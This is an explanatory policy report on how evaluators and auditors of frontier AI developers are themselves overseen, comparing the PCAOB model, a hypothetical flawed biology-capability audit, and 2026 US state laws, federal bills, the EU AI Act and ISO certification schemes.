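# Who checks AI evaluators and auditors when the oversight body is small

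## What does it mean to check an auditor?

Oversight of AI auditors means checking the organisations that check AI companies. Developers of advanced AI systems let outsiders test those systems or examine how the company handles their risks, and regulators, customers, insurers and the public rely on the outsiders' findings. Somebody has to check whether the outsiders are competent and independent of the developer, whether they did the work they describe, and whether their evidence supports their conclusions. Accounting and medicine have had bodies to do this for decades, but lawmakers have only begun to set them up for AI.

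The parties form a chain. A developer builds the AI system. An outside evaluator or auditor examines the system or the company. An oversight body licenses, accredits or inspects the evaluators and auditors. Others can correct the oversight body: a legislature that writes its powers, a ministry or commission that approves its budget, courts that hear appeals against its decisions or, in accreditation, fellow accreditors who assess it. Each party in the chain sees less of the AI system than the one before. The developer has the model, the training records and the staff who produced both. The auditor sees what the developer gives it access to, the oversight body mostly sees the records the auditor kept, and a legislature may see little more than an annual report.

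The oversight body's part in this is called second-line oversight, which can be confused with the "second line" in company risk management. There, the "first line" is the staff who run the business, the second is an internal compliance or risk team, and the third is internal audit. A developer's own compliance team is therefore a second line in the corporate sense, but it sits inside the company and has no authority over outside auditors.

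### Evaluations and audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models and systems, or of the organisations that operate them. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards.

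An evaluator can report that a model answered 62 of 200 hard questions about laboratory biology without judging whether that result is acceptable. An auditor has to make that judgment, and needs a standard, a law or a promise by the developer to base it on. Audits often contain evaluations, and one organisation may well do both kinds of work.

The standards that AI auditors check companies against are often weak. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing regulations mostly require companies to have some safety and security policy, with few requirements for what it contains. If an auditor can only hold a company to its own policy, a company that promised little will pass very easily, so Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover industry best practice as well.

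People also use the word "audit" loosely. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, use it broadly to cover evaluations, inspections and monitoring. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on AI audits that look at how the parts of a system work together. Nearly two-thirds of these propose a way of auditing rather than apply an existing one. They contrast this with aerospace, where the auditors are external and independent, the process follows a written standard that others can trace, and the tests take place at the level where the fault would appear. They note that much of what is called AI auditing has no independent oversight. This is a practical problem for an oversight body, which can hardly fault an auditor for skipping a step if nobody has written down which steps an audit includes.

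### What an oversight body can do

An oversight body's four tools are admission, inspection of finished work, re-performance and sanction. A person working only from documents can do much more with some of them than with others.

Admission determines who may do the work. Registration is the lightest form, in which a firm submits its details and joins a list. A licence is legal permission to do the work, and working without one is an offence. Accreditation is a formal finding that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial, and the accreditor renews it through periodic assessment.

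Medical laboratories are an everyday example. A patient who gives a blood sample cannot tell whether the laboratory calibrates its instruments, and the doctor who reads the result usually cannot tell either. An accreditor checks the laboratory on behalf of both, and other accreditors check the accreditor. IAAC, the accreditors' association for the Americas, lists clinical laboratories in *International Recognition* among the fields covered by an agreement under which countries accept one another's accredited results. According to IAAC's *Peer Evaluators*, the visiting accreditors read documents, watch on-site assessments and analyse how the accreditor reached its decisions, all against the international standard ISO/IEC 17011. One organisation has been in charge of this system worldwide since 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Accreditation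 covers the laboratory's general competence, and nobody involved in it repeats the patient's blood test.

An oversight body can do much of the work of admitting auditors by reviewing documents that show their qualifications, financial interests and written procedures. But somebody competent has to watch the staff work to check that they can do what the procedures describe. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an office of the US Commerce Department, quotes with approval a call from the accountants' professional body for AI auditors to face licensing, professional standards, peer review and inspection. It also warns that credentials that are too strict or too concentrated could restrict the supply of evaluators. The NTIA thinks that, with or without credentials, openness about audit methods and goals may be the most important check on quality.

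Inspection means examining an audit after the auditor has finished it. The inspector reads the working papers and questions the people who did the work. Any careful reader can check whether the file records every required step, whether the dates make sense and whether the conclusion agrees with the figures, but judging whether the test was a good one takes someone who could have run it. An inspector may also examine the auditor's internal quality control, meaning its rules on training, independence and review, instead of individual audits. This lets each inspector cover more of the auditor's work, but it checks any particular result less directly.

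Re-performance means repeating an audit or evaluation with the same evidence and access to see whether the result holds, which cannot be done by reviewing documents alone. For an AI evaluation, the access may include a version of the model with its safeguards removed, the exact prompts and scoring rules, logs of the model's answers and sometimes the model's internals. Somebody also has to pay for the computing. Brundage and colleagues also suggest measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. An oversight body that re-performed even a few audits a year would start to collect this data, which would provide some evidence about auditors whose work nobody had repeated.

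Sanctioning an auditor can mean fining it, withdrawing its licence or accreditation, or referring it to prosecutors. This work needs lawyers more than engineers. But the evidence has to come from the other tools, and it has to hold up if the auditor, whose livelihood may be at stake, challenges it.

How much of this work falls to the oversight body depends on how much checking the state has delegated to private parties, who in some industries are employees of the regulated firm. A regulator that delegates needs fewer people but has less direct knowledge of the product. Stein and colleagues split an audit into three steps (developing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence) and compare who does each step across nine cases of high-risk auditing, mostly in the United States. For radio devices, such as wireless routers, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public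 body judges only the private auditors. For aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. Stein and colleagues find that public bodies do more themselves where the possible harm to outsiders is large, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and verification is expensive. Their comparison shows who audits in each industry, but not whether those audits work.

### The body that AI proposals copy

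Writers on AI policy often use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges, as a model for an oversight body. Brundage and colleagues ask policymakers for a "PCAOB-style" auditor of auditors. Congress created the PCAOB through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as a non-profit corporation that registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and disciplines them. In a budget statement, one of its board members recalls a first day with about eight employees. The PCAOB now has more than 500 inspectors, and by law pays salaries comparable to those in the private sector. It planned for a total staff of 817 at the end of 2026, down from 864 a year earlier, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. More than 1,600 firms are registered with it. In 2024 its staff inspected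 more than 230 of them and reviewed more than 900 audits, according to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin* (2025).

Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a yearly fee on listed companies and broker-dealers rather than from Congress. The board answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which appoints its members and must approve its standards and annual budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*. The SEC (2026) approved $362.1 million for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before, and its chairman described this control as a check on the board's considerable authority over audit firms. The board has since approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which also needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

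The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* describe how inspections work. Firms that regularly audit more than 100 listed companies are inspected every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years, with a few exceptions. Inspectors choose audits partly by risk and partly at random, without input from the firm. They read the working papers for selected parts of each audit and interview the team. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing, and the firm may reply before the board decides what to publish. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay private for 12 months, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem to the board's satisfaction. These private criticisms may become more important, since the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* announces a stronger focus on quality control systems.

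The PCAOB acknowledges that it does not try to review all of a firm's audits, or to find every deficiency in those it does review. Its inspectors work from what the auditor retained and what the listed company has made public, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books. As a result, they can often establish that an auditor had too little evidence for an opinion without being able to tell whether the accounts were wrong.

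A faithful copy of the PCAOB would therefore inspect AI audits without fully re-performing them. Brundage and colleagues want to go further. They suggest that the designers of an AI version examine, as one method, having a separate auditor with equivalent access repeat the audit. Calling this a version of the PCAOB understates the difference, because the new body would need access to the developer as well as to the auditor's files.

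### One audit and three ways to fail

A fault can go unnoticed in three ways: the auditor misses it, the oversight body never reviews that audit, or the oversight body reviews it and cannot tell that anything is wrong. These three failures have little in common, as a hypothetical case shows.

Tern, a developer, has promised to test each new model on 200 questions about dangerous biology with the model's safeguards switched off. If the model gets 80 or more right, Tern will add stronger protections before release. Tern hires an auditor, Marlow, to confirm that it kept the promise. An engineer at Tern mistakenly gives Marlow the public version of the model, which refuses many questions about pathogens. Marlow's scoring program counts each refusal as a wrong answer. The model scores 62, but it would have scored 110 with the safeguards off.

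Marlow has missed the fault and reports that Tern tested as promised, that the model stayed under the limit and that no further protections were required. Nobody lied, but to a customer the report reads the same as one from a sound audit.

Suppose the oversight body has four inspectors and auditors complete forty such audits in the year. The inspectors review six. They don't select this one by risk, because Marlow has a good record and Tern is a mid-sized company, and it doesn't come up in their random selection either. The inspectors have followed their procedures exactly, and the report stands. Outsiders may even take the lack of criticism as approval. The PCAOB warns readers of its inspection reports against a similar inference, since a report gives no assurance about deficiencies it does not describe.

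Suppose instead that the file does come up. The inspector finds the 200 questions, the scoring rules, a signed memorandum and a table with 62 right and 138 wrong. Marlow kept the scores but threw away the model's answers, so the inspector cannot tell a refusal from a mistake. When asked which version they tested, Marlow's staff reply in good faith that the safeguards were off. A generalist closes the file at this point. An inspector who has run such tests might find 138 failures odd for a strong model and ask for the answers, but there are none to read, and the oversight body has no right to query Tern's model itself. The inspector can write only that Marlow did not gather enough evidence about which version it tested. That criticism is fair and might lead to a fine, but it does not establish whether the model on sale scores 62 or 110.

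Hiring more inspectors would make it more likely that someone opens Marlow's file, but the answers would still be missing. If a rule required auditors to keep every answer, an inspector could resolve the last problem with an afternoon's reading. The rule wouldn't make an inspection more likely, but the oversight body would need hardly any extra staff to impose it.

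## Who checks AI evaluators and auditors today?

Developers of advanced AI systems mostly choose their own outside evaluators and decide how much to show them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice that depends on the goodwill of a few large companies, which also largely control what is tested and what becomes public. In 2026 the White House, several US states and members of Congress tried to replace this arrangement with a firmer one. The European Union had already passed its own law, and standards bodies have written rules for the firms that certify AI companies.

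Each of these arrangements involves a company, an outside auditor and a report. They differ in who authorizes the auditor, who inspects its work, who sees the full report and who can remove an auditor for poor work. For the accounts of US-listed companies, the PCAOB does most of this itself. For AI, these jobs are often split among different parties, and nobody is responsible for some of them.

### The White House Accord

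President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control in the two-page document. A company first sets up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

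The accord had no dates, but *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports dates that the companies have since agreed with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a meeting of its board committee by the same day. Auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit.

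Companies can therefore hire an auditor a month before they settle the standards it will assess. A good auditor might use that month to argue for stricter ones, but it would then be assessing standards it had helped write.

The developer lets the auditor in and can dismiss it. Nobody outside the company inspects the auditor's work, and the accord provides for only the board committee to read its reports. American companies have a similar committee that hires their financial auditor and hears its findings, but the PCAOB can also inspect that auditor's files. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

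Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both keep the promise while buying audits of very different quality. Desai has an interest here, since Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the objection is correct. However, a strict rule would restrict the supply of auditors, as the NTIA warned credentials can do, because few people know how to test these models and many of them hold no auditing credential.

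### Illinois requires audits but licenses nobody

Illinois was the first US state to require developers of the most advanced models to hire an auditor every year. The Illinois House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments to the Senate's text. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, above $500 million. It starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

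Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. These conditions rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer applies them itself, and nothing in the audit provisions prevents it from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year.

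The audit is also limited to the Act's section on safety frameworks, which requires a developer to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on new models. The duty to tell the state about critical safety incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could meet the Act's requirements without checking whether the company had reported its incidents. Some summaries suggest a broader audit, including Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), which describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act.

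Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a clear meaning in accounting because standard-setters have written the rules down. Nobody has written equivalent rules for frontier AI, where most published audit methods are still proposals, and the Act does not assign anyone to write them.

The finished report goes to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws, but it has to explain each type of redaction as far as it can without revealing the protected information. The state can also ask for access to the report, but the Act describes this as access "with redactions".

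If state officials hold an unredacted audit report or any of the auditor's working papers, another part of the Act exempts those documents from public-records requests. The legislature evidently thought that officials might obtain such documents, perhaps in an investigation or from a developer who volunteered them, but the exemption does not give officials the power to demand them. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) concludes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted reports.

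The state plays a small part in checking auditors. The Act requires officials to review the incident reports that developers submit, but its audit provisions do not require them to read audit reports. Each audit report lists the audit team's names, methods and conflicts of interest, which is enough for an official who reads it to notice an auditor with no relevant experience. It is less clear what the official could do next, because Illinois has no licence to withdraw and its main sanction is a penalty against the developer, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for repeated ones.

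Illinois lets a developer protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and by restricting note-taking, copying and the keeping of materials. This would make inspection difficult even if the state later created an inspector. In the hypothetical case of Marlow and Tern, the inspector failed because Marlow had thrown away the model's answers. In Illinois, Tern could lawfully have stopped Marlow from keeping them. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, but an inspector could check much less from the report than from the evidence behind it.

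### California regulates auditors before it requires audits

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws about AI auditors, although the state's law on frontier models does not require developers to hire one. Both laws assign the work to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the state's technology department.

The first, SB 813, creates a voluntary mark of quality. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO). Applicants must submit their qualifications and methods, with documents that let the agency verify them. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and can reach conclusions free from the control of the company it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that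 take account of failings such as poor documentation, conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports.

SB 813 is less specific about how the agency would discover these failings. An IVO sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, with redactions if necessary. It does not have to submit its audits, and the law does not provide for routine inspection of them. An IVO with excellent paperwork could therefore keep its designation for years despite careless testing.

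An earlier draft of the law, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a larger structure, with a dedicated AI safety commission that could charge fees to the organisations it designated. Under a still earlier draft, if someone sued over harm caused by a certified AI system, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in such a case. This is probably fortunate, because the agency will know little about individual audits, and a bad audit does more damage when it also protects the developer in court.

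The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, even if no law requires the audit itself. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a firm must submit its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words and an account of its procedures. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but it does not test whether the firm is competent. The law requires auditors to use competent staff and forbids them to audit their own work or to negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. These rules apply after registration, and the agency has to detect violations.

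The agency is supposed to learn of violations by registered auditors from complaints, which anyone can submit through its website. It may then investigate and obtain the information it needs. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency instead refers accountants to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

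Complaints can reveal misconduct with little work by the oversight body, but only if the people who know about it want to report it. The client of a lenient auditor has a strong reason to keep quiet, and customers usually cannot see what went wrong. The most likely source is the auditor's own staff, and AB 1405 forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who come forward. That protection would help with fraud or pressure to change a finding, but it would not have helped with Marlow, whose staff believed they had tested the right model.

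California's AB 1405 is much stronger on records. Auditors must keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years, and each report must describe what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked access. The full report goes to the client, not the agency, but the evidence should still be available if an investigator asks for it. However, California does not yet require frontier developers to undergo audits, and Illinois, which does, has no such rule on records.

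Many people expect California to add that requirement. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards more required or expected audits. OpenAI welcomed the laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

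### Experiments in other states

In May 2026, Connecticut passed HB 5222, which includes a small pilot. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's standards of risk and harm. Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. With at most five organisations to watch, the department could get to know each one's work well. Whether the pilot teaches anything about oversight will depend on whether the department checks their assessments closely, which takes much more effort than approving five applications.

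Two measures Virginia enacted in 2026, HB 797 and SB 384, direct its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. Earlier versions of SB 384 would have created a licensing system straight away, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Virginia therefore has not yet answered any of the four questions.

A bill in New York shows what Illinois could have done. The New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026) would require a yearly report from a "third party verifier". The developer could choose any verifier until the end of 2028, but from 2029 it could hire only one accredited by a state office, which would also write the rules for revoking accreditation. The office and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request. The verifier, having read the originals, would also check whether the developer's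 redactions to its other published documents were lawful, which would require hardly any extra state staff. The bill went to a committee in July 2026 and is not law.

### Proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They followed it in July with a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Both would have the federal government license IVOs, but through different officials.

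The June draft gave oversight of IVOs to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, CAISI would have granted licences, received the audits and revoked licences for lost independence, obsolete methods or breaches of the rules. State attorneys general could also have chosen to receive all the reports. Large developers would have hired an IVO within a year of the law's passage and every six months after that. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that CAISI's director could have ordered further audits, including some to validate earlier findings. Of all the American texts, this one comes closest to re-performance. Knowing that a second IVO might repeat its work would give an IVO a reason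 to be careful that a licence application cannot provide.

The draft weakened another incentive by protecting IVOs from lawsuits over losses caused by a model they had audited. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the exception was wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But if injured people cannot sue an IVO for carelessness, it has less reason to be careful, and the licensing body would have to make up for this weaker incentive.

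The FRONTIER Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license and oversee the IVOs. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes two outside checks on developers. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, undergoes an independent audit every year of whether it complies with the Act's transparency rules. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, must also retain a licensed IVO to assess whether its safeguards are good enough.

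Accounts of the bill differ on how often the IVO reports. The sponsors' summary calls the assessment "ongoing", with access to the developer's unredacted records at any time, while Kalkar and colleagues say the IVO reports every six months. Both can be true if an IVO watches a company continuously and issues a finding twice a year. The annual interval in the summary applies to the compliance audit. A finding every six months gives the Under Secretary twice as many assessments to review as an annual finding would.

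Overseeing these assessments would be harder than overseeing the Illinois audits. An Illinois auditor asks whether a company followed its own published framework, and a second reader can often check the answer against documents. A FRONTIER Act IVO would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest and competent IVOs could disagree. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, likes that it licenses organisations to make this judgment instead of writing technical standards into law, because methods change quickly. But this flexibility would also give the Under Secretary less to hold an IVO to. The bill prohibits misstating facts, so an official could punish an IVO for that, but it would be much harder to show that an IVO weighed the facts badly.

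The government would receive the compliance audits in redacted form, as in Illinois. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. It is unclear from the summary how much the Under Secretary would see of less serious findings. Much of the oversight system has yet to be written, and the Under Secretary would have 180 days to make rules on licensing and supervising IVOs.

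Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the Commerce Department and audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year to two congressional committees on the market for IVOs and on their independence from the AI industry. The GAO could find, for example, that three IVOs earned nearly all their income from two developers. But it would have no power over any IVO, and its report would cover the market rather than the soundness of particular assessments.

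LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If passed, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in matters that include auditing and independent verification. The sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October 2026. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported, and would let the government block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. Kalkar and colleagues give the threshold as a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Doing without licences would let new evaluators start work sooner and spare the government from judging applicants in a field where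 it has little experience. But the government would then have no licence to revoke if an evaluator did poor work.

### The European Union's notified bodies

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a system that Europe has long applied to products such as medical devices and lifts. A private certifier applies to a public office in its own country, the notifying authority, and shows that it is competent, independent and insured. The authority assesses the application, or has the national accreditation body do so, and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within a set period, the certifier becomes a notified body and can work across the EU. The product's maker chooses and pays the notified body.

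The authority can demand all relevant documents from a notified body, including those the manufacturer supplied, so it need not rely on redacted copies. It must monitor the bodies it has notified, and it can restrict, suspend or withdraw their status. The Commission can also investigate a notified body if there are doubts about it, and can itself remove the body if the member state fails to act. On paper, this answers all four questions, which no American AI law does yet.

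The system's weakness for AI is that few AI systems go through it. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the company itself carries out the "conformity assessment", the check that a product meets the law. Cooley nonetheless lists this assessment among the world's examples of independent review. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need a notified body only if the developer has not fully applied official European technical standards, or if those standards do not exist. AI in a product that already needs outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes to a notified body under that product's own law. General-purpose models like those covered in Illinois do not go to notified bodies, and the Commission supervises them directly instead.

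The rules for notifying authorities and notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the original Act, the rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, largely because the technical standards were not ready. The lack of standards affects certifiers as well as companies, since without them a notified body has to work out for itself what each requirement means in practice.

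### A standard for certifiers, and the British plans

Companies can also voluntarily have their management of AI certified. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should run its AI work, with assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and regular reviews. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify companies against the first. The British Standards Institution (BSI) presented the second standard as a defence against a "wild west" of unchecked providers, according to City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world’s first global standard*. BSI sells certification, so it would gain if buyers insisted on ISO/IEC 42006.

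National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, decide whether certifiers meet requirements of this kind. They accredit those that do, read a sample of their files, watch some of their audits and can suspend or withdraw accreditation. The certified company receives the full audit report, the accreditor can read it during an assessment, and everyone else sees only a certificate. This system gives auditors a working oversight body, which the White House Accord and the Illinois law do not. But accreditation is voluntary in most markets, and unaccredited firms can still sell certificates to customers who do not know the difference.

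The certificate also covers only whether the company has procedures and follows them. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 does not test how much a model would help someone build a weapon. Tern could have held a valid certificate when its engineer gave Marlow the wrong version of the model.

The British government has so far treated third-party assurance as an industry to develop. BSI counts hundreds of firms in the country that offer AI assurance, many of them AI developers themselves, and has raised concerns about their independence and the quality of their work. In a 2025 roadmap, the government planned to convene professional and standards organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for assurance practitioners, and to prepare for a scheme to certify or register them. Certifying individuals could raise skill levels and would be useful to employers. But it would not make anyone responsible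 for checking a firm's work on a particular audit, and the roadmap did not create a regulator with the power to license AI auditors.

### The answers side by side

In this table, "nobody named" means the arrangement assigns the job to no one, and "unclear" means it is not clear from summaries of the law or proposal who, if anyone, has the job.

| Arrangement | Who admits the auditor? | Who inspects its work? | Who sees the full report? | Who can remove it? |
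|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The developer | Nobody named outside the developer | The developer and its board committee | The developer |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer, under conditions set by law | Nobody named | The developer; the state gets a redacted copy | Nobody named, though the developer can switch auditors |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Government Operations Agency, if the auditor applies | Nobody named | No rule | Government Operations Agency |
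| California AB 1405 (from 2029) | Government Operations Agency, with no test of competence | The agency, after a complaint; the Board of Accountancy for accountants | The client; the agency if it investigates | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (pilot) | Department of Consumer Protection | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Virginia HB 797 and SB 384 | Study only | Study only | Study only | Study only |
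| New York A. 11636 (proposed) | A state office, from 2029 | Nobody named, though the office can read reports | The developer; the office and the attorney general on request | The state office |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | CAISI, which can order further audits | The developer and CAISI; state attorneys general who opt in | CAISI |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Under Secretary of Commerce, for IVOs | Under Secretary, under rules not yet written | The developer; the government gets redacted compliance audits; unclear for IVO assessments | Unclear until the rules exist |
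| Anthropic's draft bill | Nobody; no licence needed | Unclear | Unclear | Nobody; no licence to withdraw |
| EU AI Act | National notifying authority | National notifying authority | The company and the notified body; the authority on request | The notifying authority or the Commission |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (voluntary) | National accreditation body | National accreditation body, by sample | The company and the certifier; the accreditor during assessments | National accreditation body |
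| UK assurance roadmap | Nobody yet | Nobody named | No rule | Nobody yet |

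## How large are the oversight bodies compared with their work?

The draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license IVOs. CAISI was a natural choice because it already employs people who can test frontier models, but it is small and does not license auditors now. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's new name, lists its duties as voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, tests of American and foreign systems, and help with guidelines and voluntary standards. The UK AI Security Institute is several times larger but also does not license auditors. Either body would have to add second-line oversight to its current testing.

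### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal 2026. According to the think tank IFP, $10 million came from Congress and $5 million from a federal technology fund, as half of a $10 million loan spread over 2025 and 2026. Reports that give CAISI's budget as $10 million leave out the loan. Congress has provided $10 million a year for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, while the number and abilities of the models have grown.

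It is hard to say how many people work at CAISI, which belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows the equivalent of 82 full-time staff for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, and CAISI accounts for only some of them. CAISI's $15 million budget suggests a lower ceiling. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee, including benefits and overheads, at about $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no extra computing and hired no contractors. The true number is probably lower.

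The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in fiscal 2027. The increase would create 34 posts, but NIST expects them to provide the equivalent of only 25 full-time staff at first because hiring takes time. The posts include five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity, but none appears from its title to involve licensing or inspecting auditors. Salaries for the new staff would account for less than a quarter of the extra $16 million in the first year. Much of the rest would go on contracts, equipment and other running costs.

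According to the same document, NIST expects to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without the increase. With it, NIST expects to publish eight in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Even the larger plan amounts to about one published report a month, though CAISI may run more tests than it publishes.

CAISI does not have this money yet. The fiscal year began on 1 October, but Congress has frozen federal spending at last year's levels until 11 December, according to Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026). Many Democrats would rather extend the freeze until they take control of both chambers in the new year.

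### Who runs CAISI and who listens to it

CAISI has had three heads since April 2026. The first, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, lasted four days. The White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over and resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since done both jobs. In July the Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, but it had not done so by early November.

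In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter in which Budd, a Republican, asks the White House to let publication resume. He argues that open findings help other researchers, and cites CAISI's published work on security flaws in the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models. The ban may not have been total, since CAISI's web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. But it undermines the case for the larger budget, because NIST proposed to measure the results in published reports. Such a ban would also be a serious problem for an oversight body, because if CAISI found that an auditor had done poor work and could not say so, the auditor's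 other clients would go on trusting the auditor.

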